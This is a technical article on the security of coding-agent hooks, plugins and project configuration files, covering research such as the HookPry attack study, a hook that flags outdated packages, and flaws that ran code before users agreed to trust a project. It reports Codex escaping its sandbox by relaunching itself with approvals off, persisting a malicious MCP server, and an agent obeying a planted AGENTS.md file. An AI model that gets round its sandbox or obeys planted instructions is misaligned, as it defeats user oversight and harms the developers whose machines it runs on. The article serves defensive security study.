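In the login-test repair, the model writes a query for the MCP server's database tool. Suppose the developer has set up two hooks on that tool. The pre-tool hook limits every query to 100 rows, and the post-tool hook removes email addresses from the results. According to Anthropic, a call in Claude Code goes through these steps:

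1. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments are valid. If not, it rejects the call before any hook runs.
2. The pre-tool hook receives the tool's name, the arguments and a field that records where the server's definition came from. The hook can deny the call, make the harness ask the user, approve the call without a prompt, replace the arguments, or add text for the model to read beside the result. If it returns nothing, the usual checks decide.
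3. The harness applies the permission rules to the arguments as the hook left them.
4. If the call still needs the user's approval, a hook on the permission request can answer in the user's place. It can also save a new permission rule that covers later calls.
5. The server runs the query and returns the rows.
6. The post-tool hook receives the arguments and the result. It can add a comment or replace the result.
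7. The harness passes the result to the model.

A pre-tool hook has more power to refuse a call than to approve one. The blog guide *Claude Code Hooks Explained* points out that its refusal holds even in bypass mode, because these hooks run before the harness checks the permission mode. Its approval only skips the prompt, so deny and ask rules still apply. If an MCP server marks a tool as needing the user's involvement, no pre-tool hook can skip the prompt.

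A post-tool hook runs after the query has finished, so "blocking" has a weaker effect than it does in a pre-tool hook. It only adds a message next to the result, and the model still reads the original rows. To keep the rows from the model, the hook has to replace them.

### Built-in and MCP results

Post-tool hooks used to have much less power over built-in tools. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Code 2.1.88 emitted the result of a built-in tool before the post-tool hook ran, but held back an MCP result until the hook had finished. A hook could therefore remove email addresses from database rows that came through an MCP server. If the agent read the same addresses from a file with a built-in tool, the hook ran too late to remove them and could only add a comment.

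Anthropic now documents a field that lets a hook replace the result of any tool, and recommends it over the older field, which works only for MCP tools. If the replacement for a built-in tool's result has a different structure from the original, the harness ignores it and uses the original, but it passes on replacements for MCP results without checking their structure.

If a hook that removes passwords from command output formatted its replacement incorrectly, the passwords would remain in the model's input. With an MCP tool, the incorrectly formatted replacement would be accepted, but so would one unrelated to what the server returned.

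### Which version the user sees

If a pre-tool hook changes a query and tells the harness to ask the user, the prompt shows the changed query and a label showing whether the hook came from a settings file, a plugin or a skill. This is the right design, since the user approves the query that will run. But if the hook both changes the query and approves it, there is normally no prompt for the user to check.

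In auto mode, the classifier may review the model's query before the hook changes it. If the hook then changes the query without approving it, Claude Code can deny the call and tell the model why. The model can request the changed query itself, which the classifier then reviews. The hook runs again and can still deny the call, but the harness drops any further change it makes, so the query that runs is the one the classifier reviewed. Anthropic exempts many shell commands and file edits from this denial when an ordinary command hook changes them.

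Changes to a call's input therefore go through at least some of the checks again. The documentation doesn't describe any similar rechecking of changed results. A false result can do as much harm as a false query because the model bases its next steps on the result.

### The case for hooks as safeguards

An instruction such as "never write to the production database" works only if the model applies it at the right moment and doesn't follow later text that contradicts it. A hook runs whenever its event occurs, whether or not the model follows its instructions. If the hook applies a fixed rule, it returns the same result for the same call every time. A prompt injection might cause the model to request a forbidden query, but it can't change the check if the hook only compares the query with a list.

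Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* says hooks provide "deterministic control" and recommends them for project rules. That is probably enough for a rule as simple as "run the formatter after every edit". For a security rule, the hook must also work when needed, run on every relevant call, interpret the call correctly and come from someone trustworthy.

The exceptions are hooks that call a language model or a second agent, which can handle cases that a fixed list would miss. The main model still can't prevent these hooks from running, but their answers can vary, so they are less predictable than a fixed rule.

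### When a hook fails

If a pre-tool hook crashes, fails to start or runs out of time, Claude Code normally carries on with the call. The permission rules still apply, but the hook's check does not, so a mistyped file path is enough to disable a safeguard. Even exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, lets the call through, because Claude Code treats only one other exit code as a refusal. The user may see an error notice, but Claude Code doesn't pause the call for them to read it.

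This default makes sense for hooks that send notifications or format code, since a broken formatter shouldn't stop all work, but it is a poor default for a security check. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set command hooks and hooks that call a web address to block the action when the hook fails. Anthropic recommends testing such a hook by making it fail on purpose.

The new setting doesn't help when a post-tool hook fails. The query has already run by the time the email-removing hook crashes, so the model still receives the addresses, along with an error message. A team that must keep the addresses from the model could instead restrict what the server's database account can read.

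### Calls that a hook misses

A hook can only check the events it runs on. Anthropic documents several gaps that a developer might not expect:

- When a developer attaches a file by mentioning it in a prompt, the harness normally inserts the contents directly. There is no tool call, so no pre-tool hook runs.
- A hook on the file-editing tools doesn't run when a shell command changes the same file.
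- On Windows, the agent may run commands through PowerShell, which a hook written only for the Bash tool doesn't cover.
- Tools from a server inside a plugin have longer names, so a hook written for the server's ordinary name never runs.
- A tool that returns an error triggers a different event. Hooks there can add text, but the documentation lists no way to replace the error message.

Developers who know about these gaps can close most of them by covering more tools and events. The gap for shell commands is harder to close. In its guide, Anthropic uses a hook to stop the agent's editing tools from changing a sensitive file, then notes that shell commands could still change it. It suggests adding a deny rule to catch some of those commands and a sandbox to limit which files commands can write to.

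A hook also receives only the call and the result, so a hook that checked every recipient in the call would have missed the hidden copies that the fake Postmark server sent.

### When a hook misreads a call

A hook may run on the right call and still misinterpret it. This usually happens with shell commands, because one command can contain others. Claude Code tries to identify these nested commands when it decides whether a hook applies, and runs the hook if it can't determine what the line contains. Anthropic still describes the filter as "best-effort" and advises developers to use permission rules for hard limits.

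This advice from the company that promotes hooks weakens the case for using them as safeguards, but hooks are still useful. A permission rule matches a tool and a pattern, while a hook can look up a customer's status or compare a payment with a budget. Hooks are most useful for rules that need information from outside the tool call, with permission rules and a sandbox as backup.

### Authorization before the call

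Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a general system of this kind, called the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists what it may do and within what limits, such as a maximum payment. A hook stops every tool call and sends it to a policy engine, which allows the call only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The passport is active.
- The passport lists the type of action.
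- A written policy exists for that action.
- Someone has verified the agent's identity to the level the policy requires.
- The call breaks none of the policy's rules, such as a spending limit.

The engine decides without using a language model. It signs a record of each decision and denies the call if the policy is missing. The design also lets a policy send a call to a person for approval, but the published software did not yet do this.

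Uchibeke tested the system with a public challenge that offered a $5,000 bounty. The challenge produced 4,437 authorization decisions across 1,151 sessions. Under a permissive policy, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of a comparable group's 879 attempts succeeded. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, so the check adds little delay.

The first figure is good evidence against relying on the model's own judgement. The zero is harder to interpret because the policy changed between the two groups. It supports strict policies but doesn't show that a hook enforces one better than ordinary permission rules would. A policy that denied everything would also score zero, so a useful comparison must also measure how much legitimate work each policy allows. Uchibeke also works at APort Technologies and designed the system being evaluated.

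According to the paper, the design assumes that the harness calls the hook every time, the policy engine works correctly, and the signing keys are secure. The system doesn't protect against a compromised harness, or against harm from an action that the policy permits. It also depends on the information it receives. For example, the engine can apply the daily spending cap in the sample passport only if something supplies an accurate running total.

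Uchibeke lists Claude Code's pre-tool hook as a supported integration. The policy engine denies a call when something is missing, but if the hook itself crashes, Claude Code lets the call continue by default. Developers can now change this default with a setting that did not exist when the paper appeared in March.

### YUL and outdated software

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) uses hooks for a narrower job, which is to check each outside software package before a coding agent records it in the project's files. Agents often add such packages, and they tend to choose versions they remember from training, which may be years old and have known security flaws. If the version is out of date or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent what to use instead. It then checks the agent's next attempt.

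The researchers wrote 60 tasks across six kinds of software project. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any package. They ran every task on each of two agents, three times with YUL and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs. They excluded the runs that never added the expected package.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode |
| - | - | - |
| Out of date without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
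| Out of date at first with YUL | 42 of 144 runs | 54 of 148 runs |
| Corrected after YUL's message | 39 of 42 runs (93%) | 52 of 54 runs (96%) |

More than half of the outdated choices came from tasks involving GitHub Actions, a system for automating builds and tests. It has no standard command for adding a package, so both agents relied on memory and chose an old version in every run without YUL. On the other tasks, YUL corrected 10 of 13 outdated choices by Opus and all 25 by DeepSeek. The 93% for Opus therefore seems to depend heavily on the GitHub Actions tasks, though these numbers are small.

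Sharma and colleagues describe YUL, a hook that parses what the agent writes, as a guarantee that agents never use outdated packages, but their own results contradict this. In two of the three failures with Opus, YUL couldn't read a less common way of declaring a package. In the third, Opus deliberately kept an older version for compatibility. In a separate DeepSeek run, the project built its package list with program code, which YUL couldn't interpret without running it.

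YUL's rule also treats the newest version as the safest. This is often reasonable because new versions fix known flaws, but it fails when an attacker has just published a malicious one. If a project had used the fake Postmark package, YUL would have rejected the harmless earlier versions and recommended the one that copied every email. Some teams wait several days before adopting an update for this reason, and YUL's rule conflicts with that precaution. The study counted outdated versions, not vulnerable ones, so it doesn't show how often either problem arises.

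The researchers also asked Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, to imitate a prompt injection. Claude complied, but YUL blocked the change. This single test illustrates the strongest argument for hooks, which is that they can block a change even after the model has gone along with the request.

However, the main experiment compared using YUL with having no safeguard. The study didn't test an instruction to use the latest version, which might have corrected some of the same mistakes. The results are good evidence that a hook can correct an agent, but they don't measure how much better a hook is than an instruction.

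### Whose message the model believes

DeepSeek flagged YUL's corrections as a possible prompt injection in 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs and in two runs with Maven, a tool for Java projects. YUL recommended versions newer than DeepSeek's training data, so they looked invented. In some runs DeepSeek checked the versions against an official source and accepted them, but in two runs it rejected the corrections and kept the old version.

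Opus followed the same corrections without voicing suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute this partly to the harness. Claude Code labels each such message as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions have the model read it as if the user had written it. OpenCode returned YUL's message as an error from the file-writing tool, without indicating who had written it. DeepSeek therefore received an unexplained instruction in a tool's output, which is what a prompt injection would look like.

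Claude Code's label makes honest hooks more effective, but it applies equally to dishonest ones. A developer who installs a plugin with a hook may be letting the plugin's author speak to the model with the developer's authority. Claude has some protection, since Anthropic warns that hook text phrased like a system command can trigger its defences against prompt injection. Text phrased as an ordinary statement of fact is less likely to trigger them, even if it is false.

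### Correcting and falsifying results

When the hook in the login-test repair removes email addresses, the model receives only the edited rows. The hook could use the same field to fill in the missing value that is causing the test to fail, and the model would then look for the fault in the code instead of the database. Both replacements arrive as the tool's result, without the original for comparison, so the model can't tell whether the hook corrected the result or falsified it.

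Poisoned text from a server has to persuade the model to do something, but a false tool result from a malicious hook may not, because the model has good reason to act on tool results. A hook can also mislead the model by accident. Anthropic warns that if a hook removes details of an error, Claude may continue on a false assumption.

Hooks can also change what the developer reads. In Claude Code, a hook on the event for displaying the model's messages can replace the text on screen. The saved transcript and the model's input keep the original wording. This is useful for changing the formatting, but the developer and the model could have different versions of the same conversation.

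Keeping the original result would make these changes detectable. For each change, the harness could record what the tool returned, which hook and version changed it, and what the model received. If the agent later made a strange edit, a developer could trace it to the server, the hook or the model. The harness could also label the result as changed by a hook. The label wouldn't show whether the change was trustworthy, but the model could then check important facts another way.

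When telemetry is on, Claude Code already keeps part of such a record by capturing the tool's original output before the hook runs. Someone still has to compare that output with the transcript, and a comparison after the session is too late to stop the agent from acting on a false result.

The record also needs protection, because a command hook normally has the developer's own privileges and could alter a log on the same machine. Sending the record to a separate system would make tampering harder. Signatures like those in the Open Agent Passport would help too, although that system signs decisions about calls, not the calls' results.

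Keeping original results has a drawback when a hook is meant to remove private data, because the record then contains the data the hook removed. A team could restrict access to the record and delete it after a short time, or store only a cryptographic hash of each original. A hash can confirm that a result changed but can't show the original content.

### Several hooks on one event

All the hooks that match an event run at the same time. If they return different decisions on a tool call, the strictest one applies, so a single refusal blocks the call. This is safe for decisions, but it doesn't undo the hooks' other actions. Anthropic notes that every hook runs to completion even if another has refused the call, so a logging hook that sends queries to an outside service would also send the query from a blocked call.

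Hooks that rewrite tool calls are harder to combine. Suppose one pre-tool hook checks that a query only reads data and another changes the query. Both hooks start together, so the first checks the query the model wrote. The harness applies its permission rules to the changed query, but the checking hook may never examine it.

Tool results have a similar problem. The developer might add a second post-tool hook that formats the database rows as a neater table. Both hooks start from the original rows and return a complete replacement, and Anthropic's documentation indicates that one hook's replacement can override another's. If the table overrides the other hook's output, the email addresses stay in the result even though the hook that removes them worked correctly.

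Developers can avoid this by putting changes that depend on each other into one hook, which applies them in a fixed order. This is difficult when the hooks come from different plugins, whose developers may not know about each other. A record of changes would then need a separate entry for each hook, including hooks whose changes the harness discarded.

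## Hooks supplied by third parties

A team that wants the same check in several projects can copy a hook into each one, but someone then has to keep the copies up to date. According to *Codex CLI Plugin-Bundled Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex addressed this problem in version 0.128.0, released on 30 April 2026, by letting plugins include hooks. As a result, a developer's machine may run a hook that a stranger wrote and can later replace.

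### Triggering a hook and running it

When a hook's event occurs, the harness runs the hook's command itself. A malicious hook can therefore do harm without the model's cooperation, whereas a poisoned tool description works only if the model follows it.

The model can influence whether the event that triggers a hook occurs. In the login-test repair, suppose a plugin has a hook that runs after every file edit. If the model fixes the test by correcting a database record, it edits no file and the hook never runs. If the model does edit a file, the hook runs and the model can't control what the hook's program does. A hook that runs at the start of a session doesn't depend on the model's choices.

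Training a model to resist prompt injection offers little protection against a malicious hook, because the model's ordinary work can trigger the harness to run it. The exception is a hook that only passes text to the model, since the text does harm only if the model acts on it.

### The HookPry study

In September 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues published *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, which tested how much damage an attacker could do through hooks alone. They named their attack framework HookPry.

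The attacker in the study publishes a harmless plugin and later releases an update that adds or changes a hook. The attacker has no direct access to the victim's machine and can't send text to the model, force anyone to install the plugin or make an event occur. The study also excludes exploiting bugs in the harness and escaping from a sandbox, so the attack relies on features working as designed.

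The researchers prepared 40 attack cases with ten goals, such as collecting credentials, using the machine's computing power and altering source files. They ran every case on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five model backends, for 1,000 runs. The test machines were disposable and held only synthetic files and credentials. The researchers counted a run as a full success only if independent checks confirmed the whole intended effect.

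The result was 770 full successes, 34 partial successes and 196 failures. The table shows the full successes for each harness, including the open-source OpenHarness and WorkBuddy, another agent product. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, using the fact that each harness ran the 40 cases with three or four backends.

| Harness | Full successes | Success rate | Standard deviation across backends |
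| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code | 84 of 160 | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| Codex CLI | 104 of 160 | 65.0% | 0 points |
| OpenHarness | 86 of 120 | 71.7% | 9.6 points |
| OpenClaw | 131 of 160 | 81.9% | 1.1 points |
| OpenCode | 145 of 160 | 90.6% | 4.5 points |
| WorkBuddy | 109 of 120 | 90.8% | 9.4 points |
| Hermes | 111 of 120 | 92.5% | 7.1 points |

In Codex CLI, the success rate was the same with every model, and in OpenClaw and Claude Code it hardly changed, as one would expect if the harness runs the hook without input from the model. The rate varied more in the other four harnesses, and in OpenHarness it ranged from 62.5% to 85.0%. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to hooks on tool use, because models that call tools differently trigger different events.

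In most of the unsuccessful attacks, no hook ran. The researchers report that hooks triggered in about 82% of runs, so roughly 180 of the 230 runs without full success never triggered one. In the other 50 or so, the hook ran but didn't achieve everything it was meant to.

### Which attacks worked

On average across the harnesses, attacks meant to change configuration to gain more privileges succeeded 93.5% of the time, and those meant to take over computing power 93.4%. Attacks meant to keep a foothold on the machine (55.3%) or let an outsider control it remotely (41.7%) succeeded much less often. In Codex CLI, no attack with either of these last goals succeeded.

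Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates to network policies, file restrictions and isolation. They recorded no run as explicitly blocked by a harness, but the harnesses and test machines may still have stopped some hooks. If a network restriction kept a hook from reaching its server, the run could be counted as a failure rather than a block.

The overall rates are also a poor way to rank the products. The study doesn't state which version of each harness it tested. Its stated main focus is plugin updates in Claude Code, OpenClaw, OpenHarness and Codex CLI, yet the three highest rates belong to the other three harnesses. Hermes's approach to consent may partly explain its rate. According to Nous Research's *Event Hooks*, a user opts in to a hook just by placing its files in a particular folder.

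### Hooks compared with poisoned descriptions

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested 50 attack targets from MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, on Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They attacked each target in two ways. In one, a hook carried out the harmful action directly. In the other, a hook gave the model the poisoned description, and the attack worked only if the model then called the harmful tool.

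The direct hooks succeeded on 46 of the 50 targets (92%), compared with 28 (56%) for the poisoned descriptions. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that the hook attack doesn't depend on the model's decision.

That explains only part of the difference. In 12 of the 22 failures with poisoned descriptions, the hook meant to deliver the text never started, so the model never received it. When the hook did start, the attack succeeded in 28 of 38 runs (74%). This is a better estimate of how often the model followed the text, and it reduces the difference from 36 percentage points to about 18.

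The 92% is also much higher than Claude Code's 52.5% in the main experiment, which used different attacks and models. The choice of model made little difference to Claude Code's results there, so the difference in attacks probably matters more. Neither figure is the probability that a malicious update would succeed against a real developer.

### A false security report

Some attacks targeted the information the model receives. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check source code for security problems. The inspection tool correctly finds passwords in the code and a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. A post-tool hook then replaces these findings with a report that the code has no vulnerabilities. The model accepts the report and tells the user that the code is safe.

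The false report contains no instruction for the model to refuse. The model could find the problem by reading the code itself, but the user asked for the inspection tool's help to find such problems.

Attacks that altered a tool's output succeeded 71.4% of the time on average across the harnesses. The rate in Claude Code was 33.3%, but this appears to represent only four of 12 runs, so it's weak evidence that Claude Code resists these attacks better.

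In another example, a plugin advertised as a security auditor gives the user a normal report while its hook collects credentials from the machine. The conversation contains no sign of the theft.

### What scanners found

Li and colleagues also tested three static scanners, which examine files without running them. They gave each scanner 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones, after removing labels that would have revealed which were which.

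| Scanner | How the researchers used it | Malicious samples found |
| - | - | - |
| Microsoft Defender | As a general antivirus program | 0 of 40 |
| Semgrep | With five generic rules | 19 of 40 |
| HookPolicy | With eight rules of their own, written for hooks | 20 of 40 |
| All three together | | 21 of 40 |

Semgrep and HookPolicy must have found 18 of the same samples, so the rules written for hooks caught only two that the generic rules missed. Antivirus programs rely heavily on recognising known malware, and the researchers had created these samples for the study, which makes Defender's result less surprising.

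None of the scanners flagged a harmless plugin. However, the researchers made the harmless plugins too, and describe them as low-risk. Real hooks often read project files or contact outside services for good reasons, which would make them harder to tell apart from malicious ones. The study didn't test specialised commercial scanners or tools that run a plugin and observe its behaviour.

### How an update delivers a hook

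The study assumes that the victim has installed the plugin and receives the malicious update. It doesn't estimate how often this would happen, which depends partly on the harness's update settings.

According to Anthropic, a plugin that a user enables in Claude Code stays enabled in later versions. If the marketplace's catalogue entry defines hooks for the same event as the plugin, Claude Code normally uses the entry's hooks.

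Automatic updates are off by default for third-party marketplaces, so a new hook in one of their plugins would reach most users only if they updated the plugin themselves or had turned on automatic updates. According to Anthropic, automatic updates are on for most official marketplaces and for those a user adds from a claude.ai account. They are off for Anthropic's community marketplace, which also pins its plugins.

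When a user installs a plugin, the details pane can list its hooks. According to the current documentation, after an automatic update Claude Code shows a notice that names the plugin and suggests reloading. The next session loads the new version even if the user ignores the notice. Li and colleagues report, however, that three added hooks loaded without any notice. They also found that Claude Code didn't ask the user to approve individual hooks, and the documentation mentions no such step.

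According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, installing a plugin in Codex doesn't make its hooks trusted. The user has to review each hook's definition, and Codex saves a hash of the approved version. If an update adds a hook or changes a definition, Codex skips that hook until the user reviews it.

This makes the 65.0% success rate for Codex CLI hard to interpret. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) dates the hash check to version 0.129.0, one version after plugins gained hooks, and the full review screen to 0.131.0. The HookPry tests may have used an older version, hooks approved in advance, or an option that lets automated jobs skip the review. In any case, the figure doesn't measure how often an unapproved hook would run for a current Codex user.

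Datadog Security Labs points out that Codex's review covers a hook's definition but not the contents of the scripts the definition refers to. An update could therefore change what an approved hook does without changing its definition.

HookPry is a laboratory demonstration, but attackers have used hooks in other ways. Tenable, a security company, describes malware that looks for several coding agents on a developer's machine and adds a hook to each one it finds, so that the malware runs again whenever the developer starts a session. These hooks keep an existing infection going, whereas in HookPry the plugin's hook starts the attack.

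### Would fresh approval stop it?

Li and colleagues report a success rate of zero, which they describe as structural, for an attack in which new hooks can't inherit the plugin's earlier approval. The attack can't work if the harness won't load the hook, so the zero follows from the design and doesn't measure how users would respond.

In practice, the harness would ask the user for approval, and some users would give it. Most testers in Anthropic's approval study failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. A hook's definition may give users less information than those testers had, because it might only name a script. The success rate would probably be above zero, but the HookPry study can't show how far above.

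Besides fresh approval for each changed hook, the researchers propose four main measures:

- A signature should cover both the plugin's manifest and the code it runs.
- Each hook should have only the privileges it needs.
- The harness should keep a tool's original output and record any changes to it.
- Monitoring should continue while hooks run, because static scanners miss too much.

Kapner (2026) notes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, part of Red Hat's guidance for maintainers, that the plugin marketplace has no code signing. Signatures would help against someone who took over a repository without obtaining the publisher's signing key, but the attacker in the HookPry study could sign the malicious update.

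Limiting a hook's privileges can reduce the harm it does even if nobody has recognised it as malicious. If a formatting hook has no network access, it can't directly send stolen credentials to an outside server, but it could still damage the files it is allowed to edit.

Li and colleagues notified the vendors of all the affected harnesses and were still waiting for replies when they published the paper. Codex's hook review, which OpenAI introduced before the paper appeared, is close to their main proposal. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* describes a similar check, in which the harness fingerprints hooks in a project's settings.

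The problem of lasting approval was known before HookPry. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists one paper on the security of skill and plugin packages, and that paper criticised systems in which a single approval lasts indefinitely.

### The case for letting updates inherit trust

People who install a plugin usually expect its author to maintain it. If the harness asked users to approve every changed hook, many prompts would be for harmless fixes and would add to approval fatigue. A marketplace that reviewed each update before releasing it could protect users better than asking each of them to approve it.

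Delaying changes to hooks can also create risk. Anthropic offers a plugin that automatically reviews the agent's code for security problems. If an update to a plugin like this changed its hooks and the harness held back the new ones, the user could be without part of the plugin's protection until they approved the change. Under inherited trust, the improved check would start working in the next session.

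Aident's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running* describes a case in which the Codex desktop application silently skipped a project hook that the user wanted, even though the user had trusted the project. To get the hook running, the user had to approve it in the command-line version and restart the desktop application. The command-line version warns at start-up when hooks need review, and a clear warning in every version would prevent much of this trouble.

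These arguments are strongest for small changes to a hook that the user has already accepted. They are much weaker when a plugin that contained only skills gains its first hook. The user agreed to give the model instructions, but the update lets the plugin's author run a program without the model's involvement. The user never agreed to that, even if they trust the author.

A harness could ask the user for approval only when an update gives a plugin more authority, for example by adding a hook, running an existing hook on more events or giving a hook network access. Users would get fewer prompts than under Codex's rule. The harness would have to enforce limits on each hook, because otherwise an update could add new behaviour to an existing script without triggering a prompt.

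## Project files that load extensions before the user agrees

The plugins in the HookPry study had to be installed by someone, but a hook can also arrive with source code. Developers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared folder with a record of every change, which can also hold settings for a coding agent. A developer who copies someone else's project and starts an agent in it may therefore also start that person's hooks and MCP servers.

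### What a repository can carry

In the login-test repair, the team's repository might hold a settings file for the agent, the definition of the linter hook, an entry that tells the harness how to start the database server, and a file of written instructions. Everyone on the project then gets the same setup without configuring anything. In *Caught in the Hook*, a report for the security company Check Point, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) accept that this makes sense for teams, but point out that anyone who can commit changes to the repository can change the setup on every colleague's machine.

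The instruction file is usually named AGENTS.md, which Codex, Cursor and other products read. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. Since September it has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Such a file can specify where the relevant code is, which commands to run and which files need special handling (Kearns, *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, 2026).

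A project's instruction file enters the model's input automatically, unlike a skill. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) studies two other places where an attacker could plant instructions: documentation and source code. Those files can influence the agent only after it opens them.

Donenfeld and Vanunu describe three ways a malicious configuration can reach a developer. An attacker can include it in a useful-looking change to an existing project, publish an attractive project that contains it, or take over an employee's account. Reviewers may miss it because developers tend to treat configuration as background information and check it less carefully than code.

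### Opening a project could already run code

Code editors such as VS Code let a project define tasks, which are saved commands for jobs such as building the program. Some tasks can start when the project folder opens. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file that pointed to scripts disguised as legitimate tools, including Nvidia's CUDA software. The scripts resembled those used in campaigns that lure IT professionals with fake technical challenges. Researchers often attribute these campaigns to North Korean groups.

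VS Code asks whether the user trusts the project and stays in Restricted Mode until the user agrees. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), this mode disables or limits tasks, the terminal, debugging, project settings, extensions and AI agents. It cannot stop a malicious editor extension that ignores the restrictions.

Build scripts can run any code their author wrote, but a developer normally starts a build on purpose. A coding agent can take over that step. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) traces what happens when a developer asks an agent to set up a project. The agent reads the project's instructions, picks out an installation command and installs the packages, and nobody checks whether each package's name, source and version are the ones the developer intended. People who follow setup instructions by hand often skip this check too, but they have a chance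 to notice an odd name.

Running code when a project opens is an old problem, but coding agents change it in two ways. A sentence in a project file can now have the effect of a program, but the operating system has no program to block when the file arrives. The project's settings can also control the agent, including where it sends its requests and which servers it starts.

### The pre-trust window

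Coding agents also ask users whether they trust a project. The pre-trust window is the time at start-up when extension code can run before the user has agreed. In a vulnerable design, start-up goes like this:

1. The developer starts the agent in a project folder.
2. The harness reads the project's settings.
3. The harness starts extensions that those settings define, or contacts the model's provider in the way they specify.
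4. The trust question appears on the screen.
5. The user answers it.
6. The model makes its first tool call, and the harness applies the permission rules.

The window lasts from step two until the user answers. In a sound design, nothing from the project takes effect until the user agrees. Even a short window is dangerous, because a program can copy a key before the user finishes reading the question.

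### Three flaws in Claude Code

Check Point disclosed three flaws in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed them. The first involved hooks. Donenfeld and Vanunu prepared a project with a hook that opened the calculator, a common harmless way to show that code has run. On startup, they accepted a trust prompt stating that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They expected a second prompt before anything ran, but the calculator opened immediately.

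This hook ran after the user answered, so it was outside the pre-trust window. The fault was that the question left out what a "yes" would allow. In their comparison of skills with MCP, Li and colleagues describe the hook as running before the question and include it under CVE-2025-59536. Donenfeld and Vanunu list the hook flaw under a separate advisory, and their account is more reliable because they ran the test themselves.

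The second flaw in Check Point's account is CVE-2025-59536. By then Anthropic had added a clearer warning about MCP servers, but a project's settings could mark its own servers as already approved, and Claude Code accepted this without waiting for the user. The calculator opened before the user had answered the trust question. An attacker could have run any command the same way.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's Anthropic API key. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, each of which included the key. Claude Code sent the first requests before the user had answered whether to trust the project, so the key could already have reached an attacker by then. With the key, an attacker could read, delete or add files shared by a whole team, and run up charges on the account.

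Check Point's report gives no severity scores. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the first two flaws and 5.3 for the third.

| Flaw | When it took effect | Severity | Anthropic's fix | Days from report to fix |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Hooks in project settings | After the user agreed, with no further prompt | 8.7 | A clearer warning | 36 |
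| CVE-2025-59536 | Before the user answered | 8.7 | Project servers cannot start before approval | 19 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Before the user answered | 5.3 | Claude Code sends no requests before the user agrees | 61 |

The lower score for the key theft is reasonable, even though the theft could affect a whole team, because a program running on the developer's machine could steal the same key and much else.

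The last two fixes, which Li and colleagues date to versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65, changed the order of events so that the user has to agree first. The hook fix changed only the warning, so a single "yes" could still start every hook in the project. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Anthropic planned to add more detailed controls later.

Check Point demonstrated the flaws in its own tests and reports no attacks that used them. But the general problem has recurred. The Hacker News (2026) counted three patches from Anthropic for malicious configuration files in the six months to July. Li and colleagues think the problem can be fixed within a single product, because the skill specification lets each harness require confirmation before it applies a project's configuration. Each vendor therefore has to make sure that its own product asks for confirmation first.

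### Why permission rules could not help

Permission rules check the model's tool calls. In CVE-2025-59536 there was no tool call to check, because the harness started the server itself. The attack would have worked even if the developer had denied every shell command. The attacker's program also had the developer's privileges, so it could have tried to change the permission rules before the first tool call.

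The project's files had also included the approval, which defeats the purpose of asking the user. Claude Code now ignores repository settings that select the loosest permission modes, and the same should apply to any other project setting that replaces a user's decision.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a stricter division between trusted and untrusted sources. The user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings are trusted. Everything from the repository is untrusted, including configuration that any contributor can edit. The harness stores the agent's authority outside the conversation and checks each call against it. But even this design would protect the user only if the check were active before any project code ran.

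### A planted file in the Downloads folder

Blocking extensions until the user agrees to load them doesn't help if the agent later obeys a malicious file. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a case that didn't require any code to run before the user agreed. The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious JavaScript package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

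Nobody knows how the file got there, but a web page is a plausible source. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file of this kind without a click. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), when the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and showed only a notification, while Brave asked the user first.

Codex ignores AGENTS.md files in folders it doesn't trust. But Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that earlier work in Downloads is enough to make it a trusted folder. Forever Security tested the customer's file on Codex and found that the agent ran the outside code in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine.

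The file was long and resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. Markovic reports that this helped the attack succeed, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Tests with short, obvious attacks could therefore make an agent seem safer than it is.

The attack also continued after the first session. Codex added an MCP server to the settings for the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command when it tried to start that server. The command would run even if the server offered no tools. Deleting the planted file would not remove the server from those settings.

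Codex's default sandbox should have made this difficult, because OpenAI says it blocks network access and typically limits file access to the current project. But KIberblick reports that Codex got around the network restriction by starting another copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals turned off. The read-only protection for Codex's configuration doesn't apply to a process outside the sandbox either.

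### The Claude Code version

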